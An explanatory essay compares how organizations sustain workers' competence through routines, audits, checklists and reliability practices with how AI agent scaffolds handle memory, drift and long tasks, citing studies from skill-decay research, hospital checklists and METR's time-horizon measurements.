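# How human organizations sustain individual competence over long time spans, and what AI agent scaffolds reproduce

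## What does it take to stay competent for months?

Sustained competence is the ability to perform a role acceptably day after day, as distinct from peak competence, which is the best performance a worker can reach once. People struggle to sustain competence alone because they forget, tire, lose skills they do not use, and change jobs. Firms use routines, handovers, records, audits, job roles and managers to keep them working well for months and years. Developers of AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as email, files or a web browser, and developers surround it with software that supplies notes, instructions and checks. Some of this software closely resembles office procedure, but researchers have only partly tested whether it performs the same function.

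### One good day and a hundred acceptable ones

On an ordinary day, the manager of a small grocery shop counts the till, orders milk, answers a supplier who is running late, sets next week's shifts and decides whether to refund a customer. Most adults could do any one of these tasks well after an hour's instruction. The job is harder than any single task because the tasks depend on one another. Tomorrow's milk order has to fit today's, and in March she has to honor the discount she promised a regular customer in January. She also has to count the till properly on days when she is ill or bored. A week of excellent ordering is worth little if the stock records go wrong the week after and nobody notices.

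A manager who is reliable on any given day can still be unlikely to go months without a consequential mistake. Suppose she avoids such mistakes on 98% of days, each day is independent of the others, and nobody ever corrects anything. Her chance of $n$ faultless days in a row is $0.98^n$, which is 67% for twenty days, about 13% for a hundred, and well under 1% for a working year of 250 days. To have a 50% chance of a hundred faultless days, she would need to be 99.3% reliable each day. For a 90% chance, she would need 99.9%.

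Most employers would accept two bad days in a hundred. The 13% figure matters because it is based on the assumption that nobody corrects mistakes. A miscount on day 9 would then still be in the books on day 100, and every order in between would have been based on it.

The assumption of independence is also too simple. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capability (success on a single attempt) from its reliability (success on all of $k$ attempts). If attempts were independent, an agent with a success rate of $p$ would have a reliability of $p^k$. The paper cites an earlier benchmark of retail service tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all of eight. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 2%. Reliability was probably higher because the model succeeded at some tasks nearly every time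 and failed others nearly every time. That higher reliability should only partly reassure an employer, since a manager with a respectable average may still mishandle every product return.

### How people lose competence

Skill decay is psychologists' term for the loss of acquired skill or knowledge after a period without use. The best-known estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. The blog post *Forgetting* quotes the study's main results. The researchers measured the loss as an effect size, $d$, which is the change in average performance in standard deviations. On the day of training, $d$ was close to zero, and after more than a year without use it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long without use would rank around the 8th percentile of the group as it performed just after training.

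Cognitive skills decayed faster than physical ones, by nearly half a standard deviation. Performance fell far more on tasks that require accuracy (−1.00) than on those that require speed (−0.32). Someone who returns to a task after a long gap may therefore work at nearly the old pace while making many more mistakes, which is awkward for an employer because colleagues see the pace and not the mistakes. Skills also held up worse when the setting differed from the one in which people had learned them.

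Other reviews report a less steep decline. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects from research relevant to workplaces, put the average loss at −0.38. For gaps longer than a day, the estimates ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the size of the loss. A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gathered 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, in part because earlier reviews had relied on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps. It is therefore well established that people lose skill during these gaps, but not possible to forecast precisely how much a given worker will have lost by a given month.

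People can start to lose a skill within a week. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review by an American non-profit research organization, describes a 1948 experiment in which performance on tasks of perception and movement had fallen significantly after 7 days and after 28. The review focuses on work that people must be ready for but seldom do, such as a soldier's emergency drills or the manual operation of a system that normally runs itself. For the shop manager, a product recall is this kind of work. She may carry one out once in five years, whereas she orders milk every day and stays good at it.

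Practice helps, but its form matters. Reviewing research on spaced practice, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) note that it often improves memory for both verbal material and skills, and that the benefit is often large, although some studies found that longer gaps between sessions did not help. A daily job provides spaced practice automatically, but only for what recurs. The manager remembers the price of bread because she sees it every morning, but forgets a promise she made once on the phone. Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice after a period of nonuse did much to maintain a team's performance, whereas a little team practice did not do the same for individuals.

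Attention fails much sooner than skill does. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it affects anyone who checks a long run of items that are nearly all correct, such as a manager checking invoices. Turnover removes competence all at once, because a worker who resigns takes their habits and unwritten knowledge with them.

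### What an AI agent is, and what it loses

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers write a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the latest information, such as an email from a supplier. The model replies with an action, such as a request to look up the stock of milk. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the work is done or a limit is reached.

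Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $I$ the fixed instructions, $o_t$ what the agent has just observed, and $m_t$ whatever the scaffold has retrieved from memory for this step. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers set by training. They stay frozen while the agent works, so nothing that happens in the shop on Tuesday changes the model that runs on Wednesday. Luo and colleagues call this property statelessness. They also distinguish the whole store of memories from $m_t$, the part that reaches the model. A stored note affects what the agent does only if the scaffold retrieves it.

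A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A session is one continuous stretch of work within a single context. When the context fills up, the scaffold can replace the earlier parts with a summary so that the session can continue, which developers call compaction. It can also do a context reset, which starts a new session with only the notes the agent saved from the previous one. Many agents keep these notes in a memory file outside the context window to read again later.

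Suppose an agent runs the grocery shop in daily sessions. On Tuesday it orders forty crates of milk, and the supplier replies that only thirty will come. The agent writes "milk ordered, 40 crates" in its memory file. Wednesday's session begins with the agent's instructions, the morning's messages and the file. The supplier's reply may still be in the mailbox, but unless the agent looks for it or the scaffold retrieves it, the agent will plan for forty crates. A human manager could make the same bad note, but she would probably remember the phone ringing and her own annoyance, which would be enough to make her check.

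People keep their habits and knowledge overnight, even when they have written none of it down. The manager still knows which supplier is unreliable, how the stockroom is laid out and what a normal Saturday is like. An agent in a fresh session has only the general knowledge from its training and whatever text it receives, so it can lose everything from the day before. However, its trained skills do not fade with disuse. If the model and the rules have not changed, it can handle a product recall as well after five idle years as after one day. It also does not get bored with invoices. But practice does not make the model better at the job unless something useful from earlier sessions is carried into later ones.

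Agents do not tire, but their work can still degrade over a long session. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. On software tasks, the average score, with credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so length alone does not explain the decline. They also measured what they call meltdown, in which an agent stops making sensible progress and begins to repeat the same tool calls, contradict what it has already observed or invent results. The highest meltdown rate, 19%, occurred among the stronger models, which attempted more ambitious plans.

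Coherence means keeping actions consistent with the goal, earlier decisions and the facts over a long run. Meltdown is a sudden loss of coherence. Drift is slower. Behavior or records depart from the goal, the rules or reality a little at a time, and each step looks reasonable. Luo and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which an agent picks actions that fit the immediate situation and so moves away from its overall objective. Both people and agents drift, but an agent that has lost the earlier context has less to compare the present with.

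### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

The most widely cited measure of how much work AI can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agents' chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

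The twenty-seven-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. It is not the length of time an agent can be left in charge, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

A 50% success rate is also a low bar for a job. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the measure's limits that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. Horizons at 99% can't be measured for now, because that would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. When METR ran a GPT-5 agent on tasks close to its horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every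 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks would differ from a role even if they were longer. METR designed its original suite to be self-contained and well specified, and compares the results with what a new hire or freelancer could do with little background. A shop manager in her eighth month is valuable because she has that background. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. The manager's job falls between a series of separate problems and a single long task. Almost everything she does is short, but a different stranger could not take over each day, because each day's work depends on the same stock, bank account and promises.

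Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were finishing, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%, although The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers had also changed what they delegated. These results are only loosely comparable with METR's 27 hours because the models and tasks differ, but success on everyday research work evidently falls off at much shorter task lengths. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR's November update included work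 that requires judgment, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Simulations that put an agent in charge of a business for a long time, such as Vending-Bench and MerchantBench, are closer to the manager's position. METR's January note raises a problem that longer tests would still face. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project given the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without help, which hardly any shop manager does. METR could not tell which, because it had no tasks in which a model and a human exchange messages over several turns.

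## Why can an organization be steadier than its members?

A grocery chain can run acceptably for decades even if each of its managers, working alone, would make a serious mistake within months. The chain gives each manager fewer things to get wrong and pays other people to notice and fix what still goes wrong.

### Giving each person less to decide

The American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon built his theory of organizations on the limits of the individual mind. People usually mean to choose sensibly, but they know only part of what matters, can attend to only a few things at once, and cannot work out the consequences of every option. Simon called this bounded rationality. He, James March and Richard Cyert made it the basis of a school of research at Carnegie in the 1950s and 1960s, as Augier recounts in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009). The related idea of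 satisficing means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. For example, a manager might take the first acceptable price for milk and move on to the shift plan.

Organizations cope with bounded rationality partly by dividing up goals. Suppose the owners of a grocery chain decide to sell fresh food at middling prices. Head office then sets a list of approved suppliers and a target for waste, and the shop manager uses the target to decide how much milk to order. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, each goal in such a hierarchy is a means to the one above it, and people at the top mostly decide what to do while those at the bottom decide how. The manager can order milk without rethinking the chain's strategy, and her superior can judge the order against the waste target.

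Supervisors cannot be present at every decision, so in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) Simon described their job as influencing staff rather than directing them. Giving orders is one of several ways to do this, and Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) quotes passages in which he discusses two others, training and loyalty. A trained cashier already knows how to handle a problem when it comes up, and a loyal one looks after the employer's interests even when nobody is watching. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), which has been cited heavily but tested surprisingly little, also stressed programs, which are ready-made responses to familiar events, such as reordering when stock falls below a set level.

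When people each attend to a narrower range of things, they can all miss a fault that lies between two jobs. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) cites an analysis of the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, in Belgium. Different people had made the decisions about ship design, harbor design, cargo and passenger handling, and the timetable. Each decision may have been correct given what the person making it could see, but together the decisions led to the accident.

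The quality of individual members still matters. Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) compares administration to acting, where the result depends on both the play and how well the cast performs it. A chain gets little use from excellent procedures if its managers cannot follow them.

### A model of drift and repair

A small model shows how much difference repair can make. Suppose that on any given day the shop's work is either on course or off course. If it is on course, it drifts off by the next day with probability $e$. If it is off course, somebody catches and repairs the fault with probability $c$. Let $x_t$ be the chance that the work is on course on day $t$. Then

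$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + c\,(1-x_t)$$

The first term is work that was on course and stayed there, and the second is work that somebody repaired. In the long run the two flows balance, so that drift out of the good state, $ex$, equals repair back into it, $c(1-x)$. Solving for $x$ gives the long-run share of time on course:

$$x = \frac{c}{c+e}$$

The manager who slips on 2% of days has $e = 0.02$. If $c = 0.2$, the share is 0.2/0.22, or 91%. Her chance of being on course on day 100 rises from 13% without repair to 91% with it, and it is still 91% on day 1,000, although she slips as often as before. A manager who drifts on 5% of days would do equally well if checks repaired half of all faults each day.

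The work stays on course for an average of $1/e = 50$ days at a time and off course for an average of $1/c = 5$, so it is on course for 50 days in every 55. Halving $e$ raises that to 100 in every 105, and doubling $c$ raises it to 50 in every 52.5. Both come to about 95%, because the share depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $c$. The chain can therefore get the same improvement by finding a more careful manager or by checking her work more effectively.

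The choice does affect how the bad days are grouped. Over a working year of 250 days, halving $e$ leaves between two and three lapses of about five days each, while doubling $c$ leaves nearly five lapses of half that length. A wrong price label adds to the loss each day it stays up, so the chain can treat the two remedies as equal. Spoiled fish, however, can poison a customer on the first day. When harm is irreversible, fast repair comes too late, so the chain has to prevent the lapse or stop the fish before it reaches the counter.

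Drift that no check can detect is a worse problem, because it accumulates even when it is rare, while common faults that checks catch do not. Suppose a second kind of fault enters on one day in a thousand and nobody can detect it. The chance that the shop is still free of it is 78% after one working year and 37% after four, however good the other checks are.

The value of $c$ also combines two steps, noticing the fault and acting on it. If an auditor would spot a fault on 40% of days, and the manager acts on half of what the auditor reports, $c$ is 0.2. The model also assumes that each day's check is independent. This overstates the chance of eventually catching a fault when the same person looks at the same ledger in the same way, because someone who overlooked an error on Monday will quite likely overlook it on Tuesday.

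### Why a second checker may add little

The same difficulty arises with two people. Suppose both check every invoice and each misses a share $p$ of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, they both miss $p^2$. If they tend to miss the same invoices, the share rises by the covariance of their misses, which for two checkers of equal skill is the correlation $\rho$ times $p(1-p)$:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

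If each checker misses 20% of faulty invoices ($p = 0.2$) and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second checker therefore catches four fifths of the first one's misses when the two are independent, but only two fifths when they are correlated. A less accurate second checker who misses 40% of faulty invoices, but independently of the first, would still be better than the correlated one, because only 8% would get past both.

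People's errors correlate when they share training, work from the same document or trust each other's sign-offs. The same arithmetic applies when one language model reviews another's work or when several agents vote, and researchers can measure how far the models' errors correlate.

Physical safeguards can fail together too. The booster rockets of NASA's space shuttle had pairs of rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first failed. When Challenger was lost in 1986, the primary seal's failure led to the secondary seal's failure. Leveson and colleagues add that the backup had encouraged the decision to launch in the cold, because managers believed the shuttle would survive even if the primary seal failed. A second check that people trust too much can therefore raise $e$ while adding little to $c$.

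### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more checking could make every organization safe. In his theory, summarized in *Accidents, Normal*, two properties make a system prone to "normal accidents": interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both, several small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow called such accidents normal, though they may be rare, because the system's design makes them inescapable.

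Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. The newcomer had presumably not spent those hours relying on the operators' mistaken explanation, which is the advantage of a checker who makes different errors.

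Safeguards can make a system more complex. Perrow warned in *Normal Accidents* that precautions may create new kinds of accident, and tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. He still held this view after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011), he argued that even good regulation and close attention to warnings could not rule out catastrophe, and asked whether some systems should exist at all.

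A grocery shop is in a much easier position, because the manager can usually correct a bad milk order the next morning. Most of its faults resemble those of a university, Perrow's example of a complex, loosely coupled organization, where a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

Other researchers were struck by how rarely some dangerous organizations failed. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organizations. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

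Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes how Weick and two colleagues shifted attention from such structures to what people do moment to moment. Workers in high-reliability organizations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch the actual work closely, prepare to recover, and let the person who knows most decide. Most of these habits raise the chance that someone notices a fault early. Weick (2007) also emphasized that these organizations recover faster, which in the model means a higher $c$. The habits take effort to keep up. Staff have to assume that each day will be a bad day, and Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary published by Finland's transport agency, says this is "not an easy state to sustain".

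Leveson and colleagues criticized both camps. Perrow's chart of risky industries puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as less prone to such accidents, has a long record of deaths. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from how often accidents occurred, which would make his argument circular.

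The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records and looked for habits they had in common. This cannot show that those habits produced the records, because nobody checked whether organizations with bad records had the same habits. A good record can also be partly luck. Perrow reports that after the gas leak that killed thousands at Bhopal, in India, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. The other conditions for a disaster, such as the wrong wind and a crowd nearby, happened to be missing.

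The organizations in the Berkeley studies also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and safety was nearly their whole purpose. A carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather with little harm, but a shop that closes whenever its manager is unsure will go bankrupt. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected in time. They count backups among the least effective and most costly safety measures, and prefer to remove the hazard or separate the parts. This suggests that a firm should first design its work so that mistakes stay small and reversible, and only then add checkers.

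### When the organization itself drifts

A checker can correct drift only if the standard they check against stays fixed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the Challenger accident and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, showed how a standard can shift. Hot gas had eroded O-rings for years before the Challenger accident, and foam had struck the shuttle for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia. Engineers recorded and discussed both problems and repeatedly judged them safe to fly with. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

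Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the judgments made sense at the time. After a flight with damage, the next would have less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur, and others were so frequent that they looked like normal operation. NASA also held a formal, adversarial review, open to all, before each launch. These reviews did not stop the slide, because the reviewers depended on the project teams for their evidence, and each review started from what the last one had accepted.

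A shop can do the same on a small scale. Suppose its auditor approves any monthly stock loss that is at most a tenth larger than the last one approved. Losses can then grow from 1% of stock to almost 10% in two years without failing an audit. An auditor who used a fixed limit of 1% would object to the first increase.

NASA did attempt reforms after Challenger. The investigating commission asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. Budget cuts later reduced the safety workforce, and a run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. Any good system of checks faces this risk, because people think they need it less when they see fewer failures. Vaughan warns that hindsight also distorts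 this history, because the accidents that the reforms prevented left no trace. Still, NASA went back to flying with known problems, and 17 years after Challenger this ended in the Columbia disaster.

A more recent accident involved air traffic control, one of the original high-reliability cases. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path, without the built-in separation that normally gives controllers time to correct a mistake. The NTSB also found that rising traffic and airline scheduling had strained the control tower and reduced safety over time (*Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, 2026).

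The midair collision over the Potomac River was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, so the system's long safety record remains impressive. But NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes, and that local controllers had raised concerns about known conflict areas. The agency did not act on the controllers' recommendations.

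## Do routines and checklists preserve competence?

Auditors and colleagues can repair a manager's mistakes only after she has made them. A routine should help her make fewer, because she no longer has to work out each evening how to close the till. In the model of drift and repair, the routine lowers $e$, the daily chance that the work goes off course.

### Remembering by doing

A routine is a repeated pattern of action that members of an organization carry out together, whether or not anyone has written it down. When milk arrives at a shop, the driver unloads the crates, a clerk counts them into the cold room, and the manager compares the count with her order. None of the three needs to know the whole sequence, because the clerk starts counting when the driver appears and the manager reaches for the order when she hears the count.

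In their 1982 book, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm around routines, which they held are to a firm what skills are to a person. A firm's members ultimately hold its knowledge, and some of it may also be written down, but Nelson and Winter argued that firms "remember by doing", according to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*.

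If they are right, a routine can outlast the people who perform it, as long as they do not all leave together. When the clerk resigns, the driver and the manager carry on with their parts, and a new clerk can learn most of the job from what they expect of him. If all three leave in the same month, the shop has only its paperwork. The theory also implies that a firm loses routines it stops using, so a shop that has not recalled a product for five years no longer has the routine, even if the procedure is still in a binder.

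Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005) note that even a routine in daily use lasts only while the conditions around it are fairly stable. These conditions include management's policies and the often unspoken agreements by which people do their parts. Many routines change almost constantly.

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly in the laboratory. Egidi (1994), who replicated the experiment with a large number of pairs in *Routines, hierarchies of problems, procedural behaviour*, explains that each player had to work out what to aim for at each stage and fit their moves to their partner's. The pairs in the original experiment developed interlocking sequences of moves that looked much like the routines of real organizations. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player had stored their own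 half of the sequence in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things such as ride a bicycle. People use this memory more or less automatically and find its contents hard to put into words.

Automatic action makes routines fast and reliable, but people can also start a familiar sequence when it does not fit the situation. A manager who has signed three hundred correct delivery notes may also sign one that is ten crates short. The experiment supports the idea that a routine can exist in several people's habits without anyone writing it down. It does not show whether a firm can keep a routine through years of staff turnover, since the players were fixed pairs in a laboratory.

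### The procedure on paper and the routine in practice

A standard operating procedure is a written statement of the steps for a recurring task. Organizational researchers distinguish it from the routine itself, though managers often treat the two as the same. In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) distinguish a routine's ostensive aspect, the general idea people have of it, from its performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. A written procedure is separate from both, an object that people may consult, interpret, or ignore.

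The grocery chain's closing procedure might require two people to count the till each evening and sign a sheet. If one counts while the other mops the floor, and both sign, the chain loses its second check even though the written procedure hasn't changed. An auditor who inspects only the signatures will find perfect compliance, because the sheet looks the same as if both had counted.

Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, use a failed software project to illustrate a common mistake, in which designers produce an artifact, such as a form or a program, and hope that the pattern of action will follow. Departures from the written steps can sometimes help. Staff at a chain store may find that counting the till before the evening rush leads to fewer errors, and Feldman and Pentland see such variation as one reason that routines can improve. The chain will miss those improvements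 if it forbids every departure, but it still has to track departures, or it may not notice that staff have stopped doing a required second count.

### Two checklists that seemed to work

The best evidence on whether written procedures help comes from hospitals, because they record infections and deaths. A checklist is a very short procedure that usually reminds trained people of steps they already know, so it is a fair test of whether writing can preserve competence that people have but do not always use.

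In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began a program to prevent infections from central venous catheters, tubes inserted into large veins near the heart. It promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and wearing full protective clothing during insertion, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer need. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 units for up to 18 months after they adopted the program. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, a smaller change than it sounds because a typical unit had only about two infections per quarter at the start. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers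 estimated a reduction of 66%.

The reduction grew over the 18 months. Enthusiasm for a new program often fades much sooner, so this is some of the better evidence that an organization can sustain a high standard in a task its staff repeat every day.

But the study tested the checklist together with other changes, so it is not evidence for a checklist alone. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and both received coaching and joined conference calls every other week. Staff stocked a cart with everything needed for an insertion, could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and received regular reports of their infection rates. A reminder to use an antiseptic is also of little help if the hospital has none. Pronovost and colleagues asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, which only 19% of the hospitals had been including in their catheter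 kits. Six weeks later, 84% had it in stock.

The study had no control group, the units chose when to start, and nearly half of them contributed no figures from before the program. Later research makes the effect more believable. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of a similar program in England, cites a trial elsewhere in which hospitals randomly assigned to the program improved faster than the general trend. *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control* reports that when hospitals in Spain first tried checklists alone, infections did not fall until the hospitals introduced the full program.

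The most famous checklist is the World Health Organization's, which has 19 items for surgical teams to go through around an operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced it at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients (about 56) to 0.8% (about 32), and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. Psych Safety notes that the results held up when the researchers adjusted for the mix of cases and when they looked at richer and poorer sites separately.

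Health services began adopting the checklist without waiting for a larger study. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide program within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were soon using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

### Why Ontario saw so little change

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Almost all of them adopted one within about two years, so researchers could study ordinary hospitals that had not volunteered. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Adjusted for the kinds of patients and operations, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither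 change was statistically significant.

The checklist may still have saved some lives. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the small drop were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the operations in the second period, which many people would consider well worth a few minutes of a surgeon's time. But the interval rules out a reduction close to the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

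One explanation is that Ontario's staff complied only on paper. From the second half of 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The nurse who records whether a team completed the checklist often works alongside that team, and a tick doesn't show whether the surgeon was listening. Nearly every hospital offered some special training or education, but the province did not require formal team training before public reporting began.

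Urbach and colleagues also point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed the whole list, and no lower for those whose teams completed part of it. Urbach and colleagues think much of this difference reflects which patients got a complete checklist, rather than the effect of completing it. Teams are probably most likely to skip items when a patient is already bleeding heavily or close to death, so the patients with incomplete lists would have died more often anyway.

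Before-and-after designs may have made the earlier results look too good. Surgery tends to become safer over time, so a hospital that adopts a checklist will often have fewer deaths the next year even if the checklist does nothing. People may also work more carefully because they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Ontario's study used a before-and-after design too, but a general trend toward safer surgery should have made its checklists look better than they were, so the design probably doesn't explain why the study found no effect.

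Selective publication adds another bias. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after they introduced the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five significant changes. If staff at one of the six had studied only their own hospital, they could have published a success, while staff at the other three would probably not have published their results.

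The Ontario patients also differed from those in the eight-hospital study. About 60% went home without being admitted, and their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues recorded after introducing theirs. The Ontario hospitals may therefore have had fewer errors left for a checklist to prevent.

Two randomized trials have not settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes a trial in which an Indian hospital randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths fell but the total complication rate did not, and the surgical teams knew which group each patient was in, so they may have changed their behavior with both groups. In Norway, surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order. Complications fell, but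 the researchers excluded the quarter of operations in which staff had not complied with the checklist, so the trial has the same problem as the Dutch study.

Scotland is the best case for the surgical checklist at scale. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study in which Scotland's death rate after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms with the checklist's introduction. Patients who did not have surgery saw no comparable improvement, a comparison that Ontario's study lacked. But here too the checklist came with other changes, as part of a national safety program. The evidence is fairly strong that hospitals can improve by combining a checklist with training, supplies, feedback and permission to stop, but much weaker that they can improve just by ordering staff to fill in a form.

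### Instruction files for agents

Developers have been writing procedures for AI agents for several years. MetaGPT, a research system from 2023, assigned language models the roles in a small software firm, such as product manager, architect and engineer. Each model had to pass the next a document in a set format, for example a list of requirements, before work could continue. The scaffold enforced this order, so a model could not start programming without a design. It could still write a bad design, much as the two employees can sign a till sheet without both counting. Anthropic later required the agent that ran its shop in Project Vend to follow set procedures.

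Most developers now take a looser approach and write instructions in plain language. The most common form is a file named AGENTS.md, kept in a repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and history. The scaffold shows the agent this file at the start of each session. The file typically describes the project's layout, the tools to use and the conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and several companies that sell agents recommend it and offer a command that has the agent write it.

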